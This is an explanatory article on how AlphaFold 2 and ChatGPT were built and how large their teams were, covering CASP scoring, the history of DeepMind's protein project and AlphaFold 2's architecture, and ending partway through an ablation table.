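# How small teams built AlphaFold 2 and ChatGPT, and what made their results possible

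## The two systems, the two laboratories and how to count a team

AlphaFold 2 is a computer program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of its building blocks. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, built it and used it to win an international test of such programs in 2020. ChatGPT is a program that holds written conversations in ordinary language. OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, released it to the public on 30 November 2022.

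AlphaFold 2 and ChatGPT do very different jobs, but people often say that a surprisingly small group made each one. To judge that claim, readers need to know something about what the programs do and the organisations behind them, and to decide whom to count as part of each team.

### Protein structures and the CASP test

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. A cell assembles the chain link by link, in the order given by its DNA. Most chains then fold by themselves into a compact shape, called the protein's structure. The structure largely determines what the protein can do, so a researcher who knows it can work out how a mutation causes disease or where a drug might attach. Humans have about 20,000 types of protein.

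A light microscope can't show a protein's structure, because a protein measures a few nanometres across and visible light has a wavelength of a few hundred. The classic alternative is X-ray crystallography. An experimenter makes and purifies a large amount of the protein, gets the molecules to form a regular crystal, fires X-rays through it and calculates the positions of the atoms from the pattern in which the rays scatter. Growing the crystals is usually the main obstacle, since nobody has a general recipe for it. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, gave an example in a June 2025 talk, transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*. The methods pages of an ordinary paper he had looked at reported that crystals began to form after more than a year. He said on the radio programme Science Friday that a single structure takes a year or more of a doctoral student's time and costs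 perhaps $100,000.

Sequences, by contrast, are easy to obtain. Biologists have read billions of them from DNA, while the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of structures determined by experiment, holds about 200,000 structures and grows by some 12,000 a year. Jumper estimates that knowledge of sequences is growing about 3,000 times faster than knowledge of structures. This gap explains the appeal of protein structure prediction, which means computing a protein's shape from its sequence without having to crystallize the protein.

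The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) tests programs on proteins whose structures have not been published, so nobody can look up the answers or adjust a program until it does well on those particular proteins. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have collected proteins, about a hundred in a typical round, whose structures experimental groups have just solved or are about to solve. They release only the amino acid sequences. More than 100 research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental structures.

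CASP's main score, the global distance test (GDT), runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the prediction over the experimental structure and find the percentage of amino acids whose reference atom lies within 1 ångström (a tenth of a nanometre) of its true position. They do the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and average the four percentages. A prediction with 40% of its reference atoms within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores (40 + 70 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 75. Structural biologists consider a score of about 90 comparable to experiment, and AlphaFold 2 scored roughly that at CASP14, the 2020 round.

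### Language models, pretraining and fine-tuning

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. ChatGPT descends from GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion of these numbers.

Engineers set those numbers in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they show the network a passage from a vast collection of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A training program then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the actual next piece would have got a higher probability, and moves on to the next passage. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next piece. To predict well across books, web pages and computer code, the network has to learn grammar, facts and styles of argument,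 and the resulting model can continue almost any text.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Jeremy Kahn, a journalist at *Fortune*, reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023) that OpenAI found it tricky to get GPT-3 to produce exactly what a user wanted. The remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the pretrained model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. OpenAI had already fine-tuned a GPT model on computer code to make Codex, a system that writes programs. For ChatGPT it added a method that rewards the model for answers people prefer.

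Different people work on each stage, so the division into stages affects any count of the team. Evan Morikawa, an engineering manager at OpenAI, told Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, that one research team pretrained the company's models and another fine-tuned them. Most of the researchers on the ChatGPT product came from the fine-tuning side (Orosz, 2023, *Inside OpenAI*). Counting only the ChatGPT group therefore leaves out the people who made the model ChatGPT started from.

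### DeepMind in 2020 and OpenAI in 2022

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It was primarily a research laboratory, with the stated mission of solving "intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". According to Business Insider, Hassabis said the staff grew from around 100 when Google bought the company to over 700 by the end of 2017. DeepMind filed its 2019 accounts in December 2020, a few weeks after the CASP14 results. Press coverage of the filing, including Synced's *Alphabet Pledges to Keep Funding AI Subsidiary DeepMind* (2020) and The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*, put the staff at about 1,000 worldwide.

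That figure is approximate, and the company's accounts don't provide a more exact one. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which covers 2022, states that other companies in the Alphabet group directly employed the whole workforce. DeepMind's revenue consisted of payments from the rest of the group for research. So "DeepMind had 1,000 people" means that about 1,000 people worked there. It doesn't show how many others at Google, such as the designers of its chips, also contributed to what they made.

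OpenAI was founded partly in response to DeepMind. Kahn traces it to a dinner in July 2015 at which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others worried that Google, which had bought DeepMind, might monopolise artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The founders set up a nonprofit that promised to publish its research. Training large networks soon cost more than donors would give, so OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money but capped their returns, with the nonprofit's board still in control. By 2022 Microsoft was OpenAI's most important backer.

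Morikawa remembered about 150 staff when he joined in October 2020, nearly all of them researchers. The closest figures for November 2022 come from shortly afterwards. Kahn wrote of around 300 in January 2023, and Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Tiny Army vs Meta-Google’s Dream Team* gave about 375 some time later. A year after the launch, Morikawa's figure was roughly 700. The company was growing so fast that one article could link ChatGPT's success to 150 people and another to 700, and both could be quoting an insider accurately. A fair number for the launch is a little over 300, about a third of DeepMind's size at the time of AlphaFold 2.

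### Who says that small teams did it

Jumper made the claim most directly, in a June 2025 talk at AI Startup School, a San Francisco event for people starting companies (Y Combinator, *John Jumper*, 2025). He showed a picture of his colleagues and said it included all but about two of the people who worked on the project. He told the audience that there are "probably fewer people than you imagine" behind such machine-learning breakthroughs. He mentioned the group's size as a supporting detail in his argument that data and computing power get too much of the credit and research ideas too little. He did not argue that a bigger group would have failed.

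Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, went further a few weeks later. On Meta's July earnings call, he told analysts he had become more convinced that small teams dense with talent were "the optimal configuration for driving frontier research" (Meta, 2025). He argued that hundreds or thousands of people can usefully work on Instagram or the advertising system, because each can test a change without understanding the rest, but that research on the most advanced models needs "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head". Meta was following this theory in its hiring and also in its hardware purchases, since Zuckerberg wanted each researcher to have more computing power. On the same call, the company forecast capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion for the year, among the largest in the industry.

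The claim about OpenAI usually covers the whole company. Analytics India Magazine called its 375 people a lean workforce and credited the results to OpenAI's approach. The same article reported Altman's praise on Twitter for the company's "talent density". Morikawa made a narrower claim. He said OpenAI ran the ChatGPT group like a small independent start-up, and he listed this and the calibre of the staff among the reasons it could ship new features quickly. His account concerns the pace of work after the product's launch, so it is weak evidence about how ChatGPT was invented.

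Jumper used "small" to mean the people in a photograph, while the magazine used it to mean everyone on a payroll. Jumper's remark is a claim about the past, like the claim that few people built AlphaFold 2, which careful counting can check. Zuckerberg's is a causal claim, like the claim that AlphaFold 2 succeeded because few people built it. Counting the people on successful teams can't establish a causal claim like that. One would also need to look at small groups that tried and failed, and at large ones that tried the same thing. Listeners easily confuse the two kinds of claim.

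### Four ways to count

The number of people behind a project depends on where one stops counting, and there are four sensible places to stop.

The **core team** is the people who worked on a system full time, or nearly so, while the work lasted. This is the count that fits Zuckerberg's argument, because these people might hold the whole system in their heads. It is also the hardest to check from outside, since organisations rarely publish it and it tends to rest on members' recollections. People also come and go over several years, and someone who spent a year on an approach that the team later dropped may or may not be counted.

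The **credited contributors** are everyone in a paper's author list or in the acknowledgments on a launch page. This count is useful because anyone can verify it, but it treats someone who worked for two years the same as someone who helped for two weeks, and organisations differ in whom they credit.

The **host organisation** is the laboratory that employed the team and supplied its pay, computers and colleagues. Most of its staff never worked on the project, but they wrote the software that the team used, and their employer could afford to let a group spend years on something that might not work. DeepMind's accounts show how hard it can be to separate the team from the host organisation.

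The **outside contributors** are people and institutions elsewhere whose data, methods or labour the project used. For AlphaFold 2 they include the experimenters who contributed structures to the PDB. For ChatGPT they include the Google researchers who in 2017 introduced the Transformer, the neural network design that OpenAI's models use. Nobody keeps a list of these contributors, and many did their work long before the project began.

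The four counts can differ widely. Suppose a company builds a program that forecasts floods. Fifteen people work on it full time for two years. The paper announcing it has 35 authors: those fifteen, six engineers who sped up the training software, five hydrologists who gave advice, four testers, three managers and two people who left early on. The company has 1,000 employees. The program was trained on a public archive of river levels, which 100,000 volunteers compiled by reading gauges over half a century. A journalist could correctly write that 15, 35, 1,000 or 100,000 people were behind the forecast.

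Counting working time instead of people changes the result again. The 15 members of the core team each worked 24 months, or 360 months in total. If the other 20 authors averaged three months each, they added 60, so the core team did about 86% of the authors' work. By that measure, it is fair to say that the core team built it. But at 160 hours a month, all 35 authors together worked about 67,000 hours. If each volunteer spent only ten hours at a gauge over the years, the volunteers worked a million hours, about fifteen times as many.

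The volunteers' million hours of work were necessary for the program. Before they had filled their archive, no fifteen people could have built it, however talented they were and however well they worked together. But the volunteers' work doesn't explain why this company's program beat the others, because the archive was public and every rival forecaster could use it. Jumper used the same reasoning when he said of the PDB that everyone has the same data.

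## AlphaFold 2: the people and the project, 2016 to 2020

Every rival had the same data, so AlphaFold 2's lead must have come from what DeepMind's group did with it. The project lasted a little over four years. Early on, the researchers gave up on the method that had made DeepMind famous. They later scrapped most of their second method as well, although it had won CASP in 2018.

### Two starting points and a false start

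Demis Hassabis had been interested in protein structure since 2009, when he was a postdoctoral researcher at MIT and heard about Foldit, an online game that awards points for folding proteins into plausible shapes. Its players need no training in biology, but in some cases they found better structures than the algorithms of the day. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. That month a documentary crew filmed Hassabis walking through Seoul with David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo team. Kahn (2020) reported in *Know when to fold ’em* that Hassabis told Silver DeepMind could now definitely solve protein folding.

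Other people at DeepMind came to the problem more casually. TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50-year biology challenge* (2025), a short summary of an interview with Jumper, reports that a small group spent a hackathon week searching Google for the grand challenges of biology and found protein folding on the list. Their work ran in parallel with research inspired by AlphaGo until the two efforts merged. The summary is second-hand, so the details may be off.

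The research inspired by AlphaGo went badly. AlphaGo relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Hassabis and his colleagues first expected this to work for proteins too. They also explored energy minimisation, which means searching for the shape in which a protein has the least energy, because the chain should settle there. One obstacle was the number of possible shapes. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) put the possible positions in Go at 10^170 and the possible shapes of a typical protein at about 10^300. A worse obstacle was that AlphaGo had learned largely by playing against itself, which can produce any number of games, each with a winner, whereas a protein has no opponent to play against.

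The team didn't need trial and error anyway. Reinforcement learning is most useful when nobody can tell the program the right move, but the PDB already held more than 100,000 known protein structures. The researchers could therefore use supervised learning, in which they gave a neural network a sequence, compared its output with the known structure, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. As Jumper told Williams (2020) in *Inside DeepMind’s four-year mission to solve one of biology’s greatest challenges*, "we know what the answer is supposed to be".

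DeepMind had given the problem to about half a dozen machine-learning researchers and engineers. Hassabis told Kahn that starting with generalists was part of the company's philosophy. A machine-learning researcher outside the company wrote on the Danish site sciencenews.dk that DeepMind sends a small team into each new field for a pilot study and builds a larger, multidisciplinary team only if the results look promising. AlphaFold's small start therefore doesn't show that anyone thought proteins in particular called for a small group. Other pilots presumably started at the same size and were dropped.

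### Jumper's arrival and AlphaFold 1

DeepMind then decided it needed at least one real protein specialist, and in 2017 it hired John Jumper, who had heard a rumour that the company was interested in proteins. According to the Association of Marshall Scholars' *The Prediction Problem*, he had left a physics doctorate at Cambridge after a year, complaining that the only application was the high-pressure hydrogen at the centre of Jupiter. He then worked at D. E. Shaw Research in New York, which simulates the movements of proteins on custom-built chips, before doing a doctorate at the University of Chicago. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *AlphaFold* (2025), he said he took up machine learning at Chicago because he no longer had those powerful computers and needed cleverer algorithms to compensate.

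Jumper joined about half a year before the CASP13 round opened in 2018. The system the team entered, now known as AlphaFold 1, built on an idea from academic research. Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes, although their sequences differ. Biologists line up the sequences position by position in a table called a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), where some pairs of positions change together. For instance, if position 12 switches from a small amino acid to a large one, position 80 may tend to switch from large to small, because the two touch in the folded protein and still have to fit. Pairs that change together are therefore clues to which parts of the chain are in contact. Jinbo Xu, then at the Toyota Technological Institute in Chicago, had pioneered the use of deep learning to find these contacts.

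The DeepMind team switched to having its network predict how far apart two amino acids are, rather than whether they touch. Pushmeet Kohli, the head of DeepMind's science division, told Kahn that this was obvious to anyone trained in deep learning, because predicting a distance lets the network express its uncertainty, which a yes or no answer hides. Xu had independently proposed something similar. A second network predicted angles. A conventional program, with no machine learning in it, then bent a model of the chain until its distances and angles matched the predictions as well as possible. Jumper recalled in Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026) that other people had designed the distance network for recognising images.

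AlphaFold 1 came first at CASP13 in 2018, with the best score on 25 of the 43 hardest proteins. The next team had the best score on three. But Xu said that the method was broadly similar to what other groups using AI were doing, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. DeepMind had used an existing approach better than the people who invented it, which was an achievement for a newcomer, but it had not yet found a new way of predicting structures.

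AlphaFold 1 also wasn't much use to biologists. Its predictions were fairly inaccurate for almost half of the 104 proteins in the test, and matched the quality of X-ray crystallography for about three. Jumper told Williams that the team had no interest in being good "in a relative sense". The team wanted predictions that would help people do better experiments.

### Starting again

The dates in Jumper's Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (2024), suggest that the team began replacing its CASP13 system before the results came out, rather than after winning, as the usual account has it. Some of the team were already working on a replacement between the summer of 2018, when contestants submitted their predictions, and December, when the organisers announced the results.

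The team first tried to predict structures without its best source of information, the evolutionary data in the alignments on which AlphaFold 1 depended. One aim was to learn how to build some physics into the network. Jumper noted that this also forced the team to throw away its highly tuned systems, which made no sense without alignments. The work led to a new component that produced a three-dimensional structure directly, where AlphaFold 1 had needed a separate program to assemble one. Around October 2018 the team fed AlphaFold 1's distance predictions into this component, and the combination scored about 2 GDT points below AlphaFold 1.

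The new component scored only two points worse than AlphaFold 1. The team took this as good news, because AlphaFold 1 had been heavily tuned and the new component had not. The result suggested that a single network, trained as a whole, could predict structure directly from sequence.

After the CASP13 results, Jumper took charge of an enlarged team. He told Scientific American in 2020 that the group had tried to build on its old approach but stopped making progress, and then changed its approach. The team also started over on the evolutionary data, with a network that learned to fill in missing parts of a sequence alignment. This did better than the earlier work almost immediately.

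The full system took longer to recover. Jumper told Kahn that for three months it was no better than the CASP13 entry and the team was "starting to really panic". He had already been nervous about leading the group, and DeepMind's management was now telling him that he ought to do really well. After six months the new system was clearly better than the old one.

The team ranked first in its field when it chose to restart, and it spent months behind its own published results with no guarantee of catching up. A university group that needed a paper or a grant renewal that year would have found that choice harder. The restart therefore depended on DeepMind's patience as well as the core team's nerve.

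### Fifteen, twenty or thirty-four

Published figures for the size of the team range from about six to 34. The highest comes from the scientific paper on AlphaFold 2, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021). DeepMind's announcement of the CASP14 result, *AlphaFold* (2020), also names the people who wrote the shorter summary sent to the CASP organisers.

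| Number | Whom it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | The original group, 2016 | Kahn |
| 19 | Authors of the AlphaFold 1 paper | Jumper |
| About 15 | Core researchers, with about as many assisting | sciencenews.dk |
| About 20 | The team at the end of 2020 | Kahn, Williams |
| 30 | Authors of the CASP14 summary | DeepMind |
| 34 | Authors of the *Nature* paper | Jumper and colleagues |

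These figures are more consistent than they seem. Fifteen core researchers and about as many helpers make roughly 30 people, the number listed on the CASP14 summary. The *Nature* paper lists the same 30 and four more, added in the eight months between the announcement and publication. It marks 19 authors as equal contributors, close to the 20 that Kahn and Williams reported after talking to people at DeepMind.

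A fair estimate of the core team is 15 to 20 people, or at most one in fifty of DeepMind's staff. The lower figure comes from an outside observer who gave no source, and it may leave out people who joined late or split their time. There were 34 credited contributors, 33 of whom worked at DeepMind. The other was Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University, who had co-written several of the programs that the project used to search and group protein sequences.

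The AlphaFold 1 paper has 19 authors, of whom 11 are also on the AlphaFold 2 paper in *Nature*, so the two papers together list 42 people over the four years. The other eight worked on a design that the team mostly discarded, but it won CASP13, and Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved* quotes Hassabis saying that AlphaFold 1 gave DeepMind the confidence to push further. In the same interview he called the whole thing "a mammoth project" that took five or six years' worth of work before CASP14, but the dated events fit a little over four years, which is also the figure DeepMind gave in 2020.

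If 20 people had all worked full time on AlphaFold 2 from December 2018, when the CASP13 results came out, until CASP14 opened in May 2020, they would have put in 17 months each, or a little over 28 years in total. That is a large effort for an academic laboratory but a modest one for a technology company. The true figure for the core team was probably lower, since the group grew over the period.

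Very few of these people were biologists. Jumper told Williams that he was one of two team members with a "bio background", and that the others were physicists and computer scientists. Even his own background was mostly physics and chemistry. The project did have specialist knowledge to draw on, though not much of it was in the core team. Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, who built the team's test sets, had a doctorate in computational biology from Oxford. David Jones, one of the AlphaFold 1 authors, had in 2012 published a method for inferring contacts between amino acids.

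Jumper wondered at first whether to teach his colleagues what a protein was. He found that working on AlphaFold as a computing problem for a year or more had taught them, and by then they "had become structural biologists". They began as outsiders, but by 2020 some of them had spent years on almost nothing but protein structures, which counts against the idea that they solved the problem because they were outsiders.

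### One score and many failed ideas

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis lists a clear measure of success among the things that make a problem suitable for AI. He told the AlphaFold team to use what Jumper calls "leaderboard-driven development". The team picked about 100 proteins that were new to the system and aimed to predict their structures well. Whenever someone changed the model, they ran it on those proteins and ranked the result against every earlier version.

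This worked because the feedback was fast. The simulations in Jumper's doctoral research had needed about a week and a lot of computing for a single protein, so testing an idea properly was impractical. A trained network makes a prediction in minutes. Jumper could see each day whether the team was making progress, and researchers who disagreed about an idea could test it.

Most ideas failed the test. Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that a researcher who is wrong nine times out of ten is doing very well, and he described the team as "ruthlessly empirical". In October 2018, for example, the team built a component that treats a protein the same way however it is rotated. Refining it didn't raise the score, so they moved on. At another point, someone removed one type of layer from the network without replacing it, and the network became more accurate. This surprised Jumper, because removing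 parts doesn't normally help.

No single change accounts for the final accuracy. Jumper compares the result to a baseball team that wins with eighteen doubles and no home runs, and one reviewer wrote that the paper contained six or seven papers' worth of ideas.

DeepMind planned in six-month cycles, and in each one the score tended to stay flat for about three months and then climb. "Some despair would set in, every single time," Jumper told Williams. Hassabis had seen the same pattern in the company's work on Go and on the video game StarCraft II, and he managed it by switching between two ways of working. In "strike mode" he pushed the team to get as much as it could out of the existing system. When the system stopped improving, he moved to "creative mode", in which he no longer pressed for results, asked for wild ideas, and accepted that the score might drop for a while.

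The chief executive's involvement matters for the small-team argument. The twenty people had a common score and his regular attention, which is unusual, so it is hard to say how much of their speed came from the team's small size.

A team that tunes a system against one set of proteins for two years risks building something that works well only on that set. The group had some protection against this because it trained AlphaFold 2 only on structures that the PDB had released by the end of April 2018, the same data it had used for AlphaFold 1, and kept the newer ones for testing. CASP's blind test provided another check, on a date DeepMind did not control.

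On 21 November 2019 Tunyasuvunakool opened the results for a new batch of about 50 proteins and saw that many predictions were within 1.5 ångströms of the experimental structures. She felt sick, because she assumed she had let some of the test proteins into the training data, which would mean the network was only reproducing answers from its training data. She and her colleagues checked the data for several days and found no mistake.

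The team had a second scare in the spring, after publishing predicted structures for several little-studied proteins of the new coronavirus on 5 March 2020. Within a month a computational biologist wrote to say that one of the models was wrong in three ways, citing a 2006 paper that reported four copies of the protein joining together. The DeepMind model had room for only two. The team spent a frantic month trying to get AlphaFold 2 to agree with the older work, and couldn't. The 2006 experiment turned out to be sound, but the researchers had misinterpreted it, and almost everything in the prediction was right.

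### The result at CASP14

Jumper has said that the team knew from its internal measurements roughly what score to expect before it entered CASP14. The assessment ran from May to July 2020 and drew 146 entries, and the organisers announced the results on 30 November.

AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 GDT across all the proteins and 87.0 on the hardest category. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) reported that AlphaFold 2 scored above 90, the level considered comparable to experimental results, on around two thirds of the proteins.

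Jumper and colleagues also measured the error as a distance. They laid each prediction over the experimental structure, left out the 5% of amino acids that fitted worst, and calculated the typical distance between matching atoms in the backbone, the part of the chain that links one amino acid to the next. The median error was 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold 2 was typically off by less than the width of one atom, while the next best method was off by about the width of two.

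On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold 1 led the next team by around six GDT points in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 led by 25 in 2020. Over those two years, the other teams' average best score on proteins of medium difficulty rose by ten points, to 75, and many of them took up deep learning after seeing DeepMind's first entry. If DeepMind had kept improving AlphaFold 1 instead of starting again, it would probably have struggled to keep its lead.

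John Moult, who had co-founded CASP and still ran it, reacted much as Tunyasuvunakool had. He wondered whether some of the sequences had already been published, or whether DeepMind had obtained private data. So he asked Andrei Lupas, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology in Tübingen, to set a test that nobody could have cheated on. Lupas had X-ray data for a protein whose structure he had failed to work out for almost a decade, so DeepMind could not have seen the answer. When he went back to his data with AlphaFold 2's prediction as a guide, the structure "just fell out within half an hour".

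## AlphaFold 2: how it works and which ideas mattered

The prediction that solved Lupas's protein came from a single neural network. In AlphaFold 1 (Senior, 2020), a separate procedure built the structure from the network's estimates, and the training program could not use errors in the final structure to improve the network. AlphaFold 2 takes in a sequence and outputs the positions of the atoms, so the training program can use errors in the final structure to adjust every part of the system.

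The easiest way to understand AlphaFold 2 is to follow one protein through it, say one with 300 amino acids. Biologists call an amino acid in a protein chain a residue.

### From a sequence to two tables

AlphaFold 2 begins by searching databases for sequences related to the protein. Standard programs then line them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). If the protein has 300 amino acids and the search finds 1,000 relatives, the table has 1,001 rows, one per sequence, and 300 columns, one per position. The system also searches the Protein Data Bank (PDB) for structures of similar proteins, which it can use as templates.

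The network then sets up another table, with a row and a column for every residue, so each of its 90,000 entries concerns one pair. The entry for residues 12 and 80 holds a list of numbers describing how the two are positioned relative to each other. Training determines what each number represents. The network has to estimate from the finished table how far apart the residues in each pair are, which forces it to store something like distances there.

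Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 related sequences, while going beyond about 100 added little. Their explanation is that the network needs evolutionary information to find the protein's rough shape, but needs little more to refine it.

### Forty-eight rounds of exchange

The MSA table and the pair table go through a stack of 48 blocks called the Evoformer. Each block updates both tables, using each to improve the other.

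Much of this work relies on attention, the operation the Transformer is built on. To update one entry in a table, the network takes a weighted average of other entries. It calculates the weights from the entries themselves, so that relevant ones count for more. In the MSA table, attention runs along each row to relate positions within one sequence, and down each column to relate what different species have at the same position.

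The block then uses the MSA table to update the pair table. As a simplified example, let +1 stand for a large amino acid and −1 for a small one. Suppose that in four related sequences, position 12 has the values +1, −1, +1, −1 and position 80 has −1, +1, −1, +1. Multiplying the two values within each sequence gives −1 every time, so the average is −1, a strong sign that the positions change together. Position 50 has +1, +1, −1, −1. Its products with position 12 are +1, −1, −1, +1, which average zero, so there is no sign of a link. The real network uses long lists of numbers instead of single values, and it learns during training how to represent the amino acids as numbers.

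Information also flows from the pair table back to the MSA table. When the network updates the MSA table along a row, the pair table alters the weights. If the pair table suggests that residues 12 and 80 touch, position 80 counts for more in the update of position 12. Earlier networks passed evolutionary information to the pair table only once. AlphaFold 2 repeats the exchange 48 times, so a better guess about the geometry can change how the network reads the evolutionary evidence, and the new reading can improve the geometry.

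### Why triangles help

If the pair table implies that residues i and k are 5 Å (ångströms) apart and k and j are 6 Å apart, then i and j can't be more than 11 Å apart, the length of the route through k. They also can't be closer than 1 Å. If the table implies that i and j are 20 Å apart, at least one of the three entries must be wrong.

A protein of 300 residues has about 45,000 pairs of residues, so contradictions of this kind arise easily. AlphaFold 2 addresses them in the pair table. To update the entry for i and j, the network combines the entry for i and k with the entry for k and j, for every residue k, so the update uses evidence from 300 routes at once. If most routes point to a distance of about 9 Å, the network can learn to lower an estimate of 20 Å towards that value.

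The researchers specified only which entries feed into which, and the network learned from known structures what to do with them. They did not write the triangle rule into the program.

Each block makes these updates in two ways. In the multiplicative version, which Xu, Xu and Li (2023), in *Toward the appropriate interpretation of Alphafold2*, liken to passing messages between the points of a graph, the network multiplies the numbers for two sides of each triangle and adds up the results over all k:

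new entry (i, j) = sum over k of a(i, k) × b(j, k)

Here a and b are two sets of numbers that the network derives from the pair table. The other version is a form of attention, in which the weight given to side (i, k) also depends on the side (k, j) that closes the triangle. The team developed the multiplicative update as a replacement for triangle attention that needs less computation. Either one alone gave accurate structures, but the team kept both because the combination was more accurate.

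### Turning the tables into a shape

The last block outputs two tables of numbers, which another part of the network, the structure module, turns into a shape. It treats each residue as a small rigid triangle formed by three backbone atoms, with its own position and orientation. All 300 triangles start in the same place, facing the same way, an arrangement Jumper described to Machine Learning Street Talk as "the world's least physical structure". The module then shifts and turns every triangle over a few rounds.

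AlphaFold 2 moves the triangles independently, as if they weren't joined in a chain. AlphaFold 1 had kept the chain intact and changed only the angles at which it bent. Jumper compared that to controlling a robot arm with 900 joints, where a turn near the shoulder swings everything beyond it, so the program has to take many small steps. The independent triangles can reach their places in perhaps four or eight steps. Their movement breaks the chain along the way, but the network learns from its examples how far apart neighbouring residues should be. A conventional physics program then corrects the remaining faults, which makes the structure chemically sensible but not more accurate.

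In each round the module uses an operation called invariant point attention (IPA). Each triangle carries a few imaginary points whose positions are fixed relative to it. The module calculates where these points lie in space and gives more weight to pairs of residues whose points are close together. It uses only the distances between points, so the weights are invariant: rotating the whole protein doesn't change them. The network therefore doesn't have to learn that a protein is the same object whichever way it faces. The shifts and turns that follow are equivariant, meaning they rotate with the protein.

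The network then feeds its results back to the beginning and runs all the blocks again, for four passes in total. The team calls this recycling. Jumper explained that hard proteins seemed to need more layers than easy ones, and that rerunning the existing layers was a way to get the effect of more layers when the chip had no memory left for new ones.

To see how the predicted shape develops, the team also trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This gave them 192 intermediate structures over the four passes. For the protein LmrP, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a small SARS-CoV-2 protein, the network rearranged the pieces several times and needed nearly its full depth.

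Finally, the network estimates how far each part of its prediction can be trusted. It does this by predicting its own score on lDDT, which measures how accurate the distances between a residue and its neighbours are. Training uses proteins whose structures are known, so the real score can be calculated and the network can learn to predict it. The predicted score, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100. Jumper and colleagues checked it on 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the training data. On average, a chain with a pLDDT of 90 had a real score of about 89, although individual chains varied (the correlation was 0.76). DeepMind also used these estimates to choose between predictions from five trained versions of the network, keeping the one with the highest confidence.

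### Measuring the error and making more examples

To train the network, the team needed a number that says how wrong a predicted structure is. They invented one, the frame-aligned point error (FAPE). Imagine standing on residue i, facing the way its triangle faces, and noting where atom j appears to be. Do the same on residue i in the true structure. The distance between the two apparent positions is the error of atom j as seen from residue i. FAPE averages this over every residue and every atom. In symbols, following the calculation that MindSpore's *mindsponge.metrics.frame_aligned_point_error* sets out for programmers:

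FAPE = (1 / 10 Å) × average over i and j of min( 10 Å, | Tᵢ⁻¹(xⱼ) − Tᵢ*⁻¹(xⱼ*) | )

In the formula, xⱼ is the position of atom j, Tᵢ⁻¹ converts a position into coordinates relative to residue i, and the asterisks mark the true structure. The cap of 10 Å keeps a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the average. The team removed the cap for about one training batch in ten.

FAPE penalises a residue that faces the wrong way even if it is in the right place. If the network turns one residue's triangle by 90 degrees, an atom 5 Å away in the plane of the turn appears about 7 Å out of place as seen from that triangle, though neither has changed position. Orientation matters because a residue's side chain, the part that differs between the twenty amino acids, sticks out in a direction set by the backbone. FAPE also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which has the same distances between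 atoms, because it compares where atoms lie as seen from each residue.

Besides FAPE, the training loss included several smaller terms. One scored the distances predicted from the pair table, and another scored how well the network recovered amino acids that had been randomly hidden or altered in the MSA. The team first trained on stretches of 256 residues, then fine-tuned on stretches of 384 with an extra penalty for impossible geometry.

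The PDB had a limited number of known structures to train on, so the team made more training data through self-distillation. They trained a network on the PDB alone and used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences with no experimental structure. According to seongokryu's technical blog, the team got this set by filtering 6.3 million sequences, removing near-duplicates, very short or very long proteins, and proteins with fewer than 200 relatives. They masked the low-confidence parts of each prediction, then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from the predictions and 25% from the PDB.

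A network trained on another network's predictions can copy their mistakes, but two things limit this. The filter removes the least reliable parts of the predictions, and the new network is trained on cropped proteins and thinner alignments. It has to reach the old network's answer from less information, which pushes it towards better methods. Jumper and colleagues reported that training on these predictions considerably improved accuracy, although the design already reached high accuracy on PDB data alone.

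### Taking the system apart

The team ran ablations to find out which of these ideas mattered. They trained versions of the network without a particular part and compared each with the average of three complete versions. They tested them on 87 protein domains (compact sections of a protein) from CASP14 and on 2,261 newer PDB chains that had no close template.

Jumper has quoted some of the results in interviews, as rounded figures from memory, and compared them with the total gap of about 30 GDT points between AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 1. Jumper and colleagues also measured the effect of withholding one or both of two large sequence databases, BFD and MGnify, from the search for related sequences, without changing the network.

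| What the team removed | GDT points lost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Raw alignment, replaced by statistics on pairs of positions | 1 to 2 | Machine Learning Street Talk |
| IPA | 2 to 2.5 | Machine Learning Street Talk |
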